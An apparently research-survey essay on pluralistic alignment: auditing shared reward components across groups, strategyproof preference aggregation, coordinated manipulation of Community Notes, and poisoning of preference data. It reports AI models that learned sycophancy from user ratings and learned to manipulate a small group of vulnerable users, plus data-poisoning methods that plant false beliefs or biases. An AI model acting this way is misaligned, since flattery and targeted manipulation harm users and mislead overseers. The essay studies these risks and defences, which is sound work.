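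**Refitting on disjoint groups.** The shared component can be fitted separately on groups likely to disagree, such as people from different countries or political camps, with equal amounts of data. Each group's component then scores the same answers. If group membership makes no difference, the scores should correlate about as well as they do between random halves, 0.92 in the case above. A correlation well below that would count against a consensus, but a low cosine between the components would not. Eldagla and colleagues used only English-language choices, so their population direction leaves out about two thirds of the Community Alignment dataset.

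Measuring the shared component's accuracy separately for each group can reveal gaps that overall accuracy hides. If the component is right 70% of the time for nine tenths of users and 40% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 67%. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found a smaller gap between dialects, with reward models on average 4 percentage points less accurate on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English.

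Using several reward models may not help the groups whose opinions they match poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the answers that seven reward models preferred on American survey questions with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Low accuracy for a group can also occur because its members often contradict themselves, so this step works best with repeated judgments. Accuracy clearly below 50% is harder to explain this way, because careless clicking alone would move it towards 50%, not below it.

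**Searching for unlisted groups.** People whose preferences run opposite to the shared component's rankings may have no demographic label in common. A developer can look for users whose choices the component predicts correctly less than half the time, but many users will fall below half by chance. The median PRISM user has 15 held-out pairs. If the component had the same 63% chance of being right on every pair for everyone, about 15% of users with 15 pairs would still fall below half. To account for this, the developer can identify low-scoring users from one part of their choices and test them on the rest.

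Romanova and colleagues found a similarly misleading pattern. In their news test, the 10% of users most affected by a random swap accounted for 51% of the total effect. This doesn't show that they were a distinct group, because the effect would have looked almost as concentrated if it had been the same for every user.

**Checking the trained policy.** A policy can differ a lot from the reward model used to train it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance. Training can also exaggerate the shared part. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that recommends beauty products to 15,750 test users. They split the model's reward into each product's average score across all users and each user's deviation from that average.

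| Source of recommendations | Different products ranked first for someone |
|---|---|
| Scoring model used directly | 3,407 |
| Policy before reward training | 1,317 |
| Policy trained on the full reward | 837 |
| Policy trained on the average part only | 32 |
| Policy trained on the personal part only | 1,830 |

The scoring model was well personalised, but training on its scores pushed the policy towards the same few products for everyone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have shown this. Results were worse for users whose next product was only moderately popular.

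Fixes to a reward model can carry over to policies trained on it. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the head of a reward model to remove unwanted attributes, and policies trained on the edited rewards were less wordy and flattered users less. To check a shared component, the developer would train a policy on it alone and ask people from each group whether its answers are acceptable. This step takes the most resources, but it is the only one that measures acceptance directly. The others rely on choices between two answers, and a person might dislike both equally.

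## How can the separation be exploited, and what protects it?

The methods and audits so far assume that people report their preferences honestly. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that raters who know how a developer will combine their choices may get results they like better by misreporting them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) models a company that uses malicious users to corrupt a competitor's preference data. Developers may also find it convenient to claim that whatever they have trained reflects a consensus.

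### Raters who misstate their preferences

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big)\big]$$

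Here $D_i^*$ contains rater $i$'s honest choices, $\tilde D_i$ contains choices based on any false preferences, and $D_{-i}$ contains everyone else's choices. The method turns these data into a policy $\hat\pi$, and $J_i$ is rater $i$'s true reward from it.

Adding up or averaging people's rewards fails this test. In an example with three raters and two qualities, detail and bullet points, answer A scores 1 for detail and 0 for bullet points, and answer B scores the reverse.

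| | Weight on detail | Weight on bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 1, strategic | −0.5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, A's total is 1.5 and B's is 0, so the policy gives answer A. If rater 1 pretends to love bullet points, B's total rises to 2 and the policy gives answer B. Rater 1 avoids an answer they mildly dislike, while the other two lose the answer they wanted. The lie has no downside for rater 1, because nobody in the group cares about bullet points.

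Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar lie, in an example with three qualities, to prove that a single strategic rater can reduce the group's welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The loss grows with the size of the rewards, so it has no fixed limit. However, the proof lets that rater report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, which with 1,001 raters means 1,000 times as strong as any other person's. Scaling each rater's weights to the same overall length would block this example and the one in the table. But it would also discard real differences in how much people care, and a strategic rater could still tip a close decision.

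Raters can manipulate the worst-off rule too. Suppose one answer gives two raters 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.75 and 0.375. The rule picks the first answer. But if the first rater pretends that this answer is worthless to them, the rule picks the second, and the first rater gets 0.75.

Fully preventing manipulation can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare for $k$ raters, or 1% for 100 raters. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a deterministic voting rule can select any of three or more options and nobody can manipulate it, the rule must always pick the same voter's favourite, which may be worth almost nothing to everyone else.

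To fix this, they estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each quality. In the example, the median weights are 1 for detail and 0 for bullet points, and they don't change even if rater 1 reports a weight of 2,000 for bullet points. Because the estimates are uncertain, they compute a range of plausible weights for each rater and train the policy for the least favourable medians within those ranges.

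The median has costs of its own. It ignores strong feelings, so if rater 1 really did hate detail, with a weight of −10, the median would still be 1. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can vary each quality independently of the others, which is doubtful for qualities such as detail and brevity. And it needs a lot of data. With $d$ qualities and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost welfare is roughly

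$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The second term grows with the number of raters. With 100 raters, and ignoring constants, each rater must make about a million comparisons before the second term shrinks to the size of the first. Real performance may be much better than this bound, but the theory guarantees little for datasets in which a typical person makes 19 or 67 comparisons.

A simpler defence counts only which answer each rater prefers, not how strongly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that settling each question by such a vote is strategyproof, provided that a vote for an answer never counts against it. One version follows a randomly chosen rater on each question. Ordinary pooled training comes close to this version if raters never contradict themselves and the questions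 are the same in use as in training.

This is consistent with the earlier examples because the two results concern different policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities given by the pooled reward. If the policy instead always gives the answer with the highest pooled reward, votes on one pair of answers can change the winner of another pair. This is the weakness of the Borda count, and it restores the incentive to lie.

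Following random raters can also lose almost all the attainable welfare when a small group strongly wants something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chat answers from Community Alignment, but some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators did worse than if the model had picked answers by coin toss. A developer can guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, though this lowers average welfare. But the guarantee relies on what people report, and the worst-off rule is a special case of it, so it gives raters a new reason to exaggerate how badly an answer affects them.

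*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a weaker standard than full strategyproofness, under which a group's true share of the population limits what it can gain by manipulation.

### Manufactured agreement

Community Notes resists ordinary vote-stuffing because it discounts support that a shared viewpoint can explain. It is more vulnerable to a group that pretends to hold several viewpoints. The system infers raters' positions from their past votes, so accounts under common control can build voting records typical of opposing camps and then all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, July 2026) reports a simulation in which 100 such accounts ended up spread across both sides of the viewpoint axis, from −0.4 to 0.4.

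The researchers then calculated how many notes fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold of 0.40.

| Notes with a bridging score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

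The paper's main figure, 10.7% of lower-quality notes, assumes the accounts can take any position between −1 and 1. The 7.0% figure is better supported because it uses only positions the simulated accounts reached. "Lower-quality" here means a bridging score below the median. Some of these notes may be accurate, since Laprevotte found that many good notes fall short only because few people have rated them.

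The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The bridging score is the height of a fitted line at the middle of the viewpoint axis, and a "not helpful" rating far out on one side can tilt the line and raise its height at the middle.

These figures come from the core model alone, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, and it recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis, although this does little against accounts already positioned on both sides. Displayed notes also attract more ratings, so a manipulated note may not stay up for long.

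In response to the study, X deployed a check based on ratings it requests from contributors, rather than ratings they volunteer. The system computes a second score from the requested ratings and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. A coordinated group can't control which notes X asks its accounts to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30 without this check, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. If X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, the group would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. This estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from attacks on the live site, and several of the researchers work on Community Notes. The reasoning is still sound, and unlike most alternatives, sampling doesn't delay good notes much or exclude honest contributors.

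Stricter identity checks would also make manipulation harder, but they would keep out some legitimate raters. Verification can show that an account belongs to one person, but not that the person votes sincerely.

People can fake any viewpoint that a system infers from their behaviour, including the personal weights in a reward model, which are inferred from their choices. If a developer rewarded chat answers for winning approval across inferred viewpoints, a coordinated group could fake that approval by imitating the viewpoints. Asking people for their views doesn't solve the problem, because lying on a questionnaire is even easier than building up a false voting record. Inviting a random sample of people and choosing which answers each of them rates protects against both faked behaviour and false questionnaire answers.

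### Personal feedback that changes the model for everyone

Users can influence a shared model without coordinating if the developer trains its weights on their everyday feedback. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, updates all of its model's weights using signals from user interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. *COPE* (2026) also updates shared weights as it personalizes. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), one model learned three compatible user preferences in succession, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. The paper presents this retention as a success, but in a system with many users, it also means that one person's taste can persist in the answers that the next person gets.

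The safest design keeps personal feedback out of the shared weights. LINEUP, the replacement for private adapters, works this way. Sui and colleagues freeze everything shared before they fit a new user's eight numbers, so that user's feedback can't affect anyone else. The shared weights still depend on the users whose data trained them.

One well-known failure involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings of their own conversations thus helped change the model for everyone.

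OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. Its tests had failed to stop the release because users in a small trial liked the new model, and no test measured flattery directly. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The company has since committed to blocking releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in another deployed system. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so models trained to predict these ratings learned to associate flattery with approval. After a failed experiment, the team decided not to train the policy directly on such predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Average results can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing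 LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated feedback and found that the models learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable while treating the others normally.

Deliberate misuse can go further. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary preference data mixed with ratings from a simulated malicious user, who could only write prompts and rate the answers. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on as many as 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, adding 100 malicious examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

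The effect was usually much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly gave the correct information about the invented animal and the news, and even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. The figures with DPO were far lower than with the main training method, about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

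The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data, so a fixed cap on each person's ratings is safer than a percentage cap. A 1% cap allows one person 100 ratings in a dataset of 10,000, and more as the dataset grows. LoRe's practice of averaging each user's loss before adding up the users would also help, because a hundred ratings from one person then carry no more weight than one. Hillel and colleagues didn't test a cap, so the evidence for it is indirect. A cap also fails against someone with many accounts unless the developer verifies identities.

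### Corrupted preference data

Random errors do less harm than targeted ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in random comparisons. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one. When half the labels were wrong, the data held no information about preferences, and the scores tended to follow answer length. A shared component trained on poor data may therefore contain a preference for long answers that nobody expressed.

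Targeted corruption needs much less corrupted data. An older study, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), added comparisons that favoured a positive or negative mention of a particular company or group, equal to 1% to 5% of the original data. On average, the resulting reward models scored the planted text higher than the answer people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of cases. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a normal held-out test would not have revealed the corruption.

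Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the planted examples were too similar to genuine ones for detection to work well. Fine-tuning the policy and training the reward model on different data reduced the effect. Caps and medians might help too, but both require a record of who made each choice, which many preference datasets lack.

Corruption can also enter through adapters. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send only weight updates, which a server combines into a shared model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested whether malicious participants could make the shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. When 10% of participants were malicious, the refusal rate stayed below 10%, but it rose as the share of malicious participants grew. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that malicious LoRA updates differ enough from harmless ones for the server to filter them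 out. This is more encouraging than the results on detecting planted comparisons, but a filter for unusual updates could also exclude honest participants with unusual preferences, whom a personalized system is supposed to serve.

### Keeping shared rules out of reach

Users may also want to weaken the shared rules in their own version of a model. It can even happen by accident, as when Dong and colleagues' reward models became worse at judging safety after training on individual tastes. If safety is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough personal term can outweigh it. A developer can instead make the shared rules a condition:

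$$\max_y\; r_u(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) = 1$$

The check $c$ equals 1 if an answer follows the shared rules and 0 if it doesn't. The personal reward ranks only the answers that pass, so an answer that breaks the rules is excluded however strongly a user prefers it.

The success of Lin and Brown's baseline that learned safety from separate judgments somewhat supports this approach. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that when a fixed rule checks a model's answers during training, attackers have no outside preference labels to corrupt. This works for questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. But a person or a trained model usually has to judge whether a reply is respectful, and an attacker could try to corrupt that model's training data too.

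### Operators who misdescribe what they built

A developer can present its own choices as other people's consensus without corrupting any data, because even routine cleaning can change the majority view. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. There are good reasons to remove careless raters, but a developer who publishes only the filtered result hides that decision and its effect on the verdicts.

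Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that welfare floors and explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They reply that pooled training already involves such weights, which depend on who happens to be in the rating pool. Stating the weights openly at least lets other people dispute them.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) goes further by making the whole decision visible. Personal reward models built on shared basis rewards act as a jury that ranks several candidate answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. In a test with simulated people holding values from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing either the jury's members or the voting rule substantially changed the results. An operator who chooses both can therefore strongly influence the "collective" answer. But with a record of the jurors' rankings, an auditor can recount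 the votes under another rule or with different jurors.

Freedman suggests a diverse jury may also be harder for a policy to exploit than a single reward model. This holds for flaws in one juror's weights but not for flaws in the basis rewards, which every juror shares. If the basis rewards leave out a quality that people care about, no juror can vote on it.

Operators can also sell personalization that does nothing for the customer, or that merely improves answers for everyone. Ma and colleagues found that reward models built for personalization were mostly worse than ordinary ones, so customers have reason to be suspicious. The best protection is a blind comparison in which users judge answers from their own version of the model, another user's version and a single version adapted to everyone. A personalized product should beat both alternatives. *COPE* includes a blind test in which one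 human annotator compared 204 pairs of answers from *COPE* and a rival method. Because only one person judged the answers, the test can't show that different users each prefer their own version.
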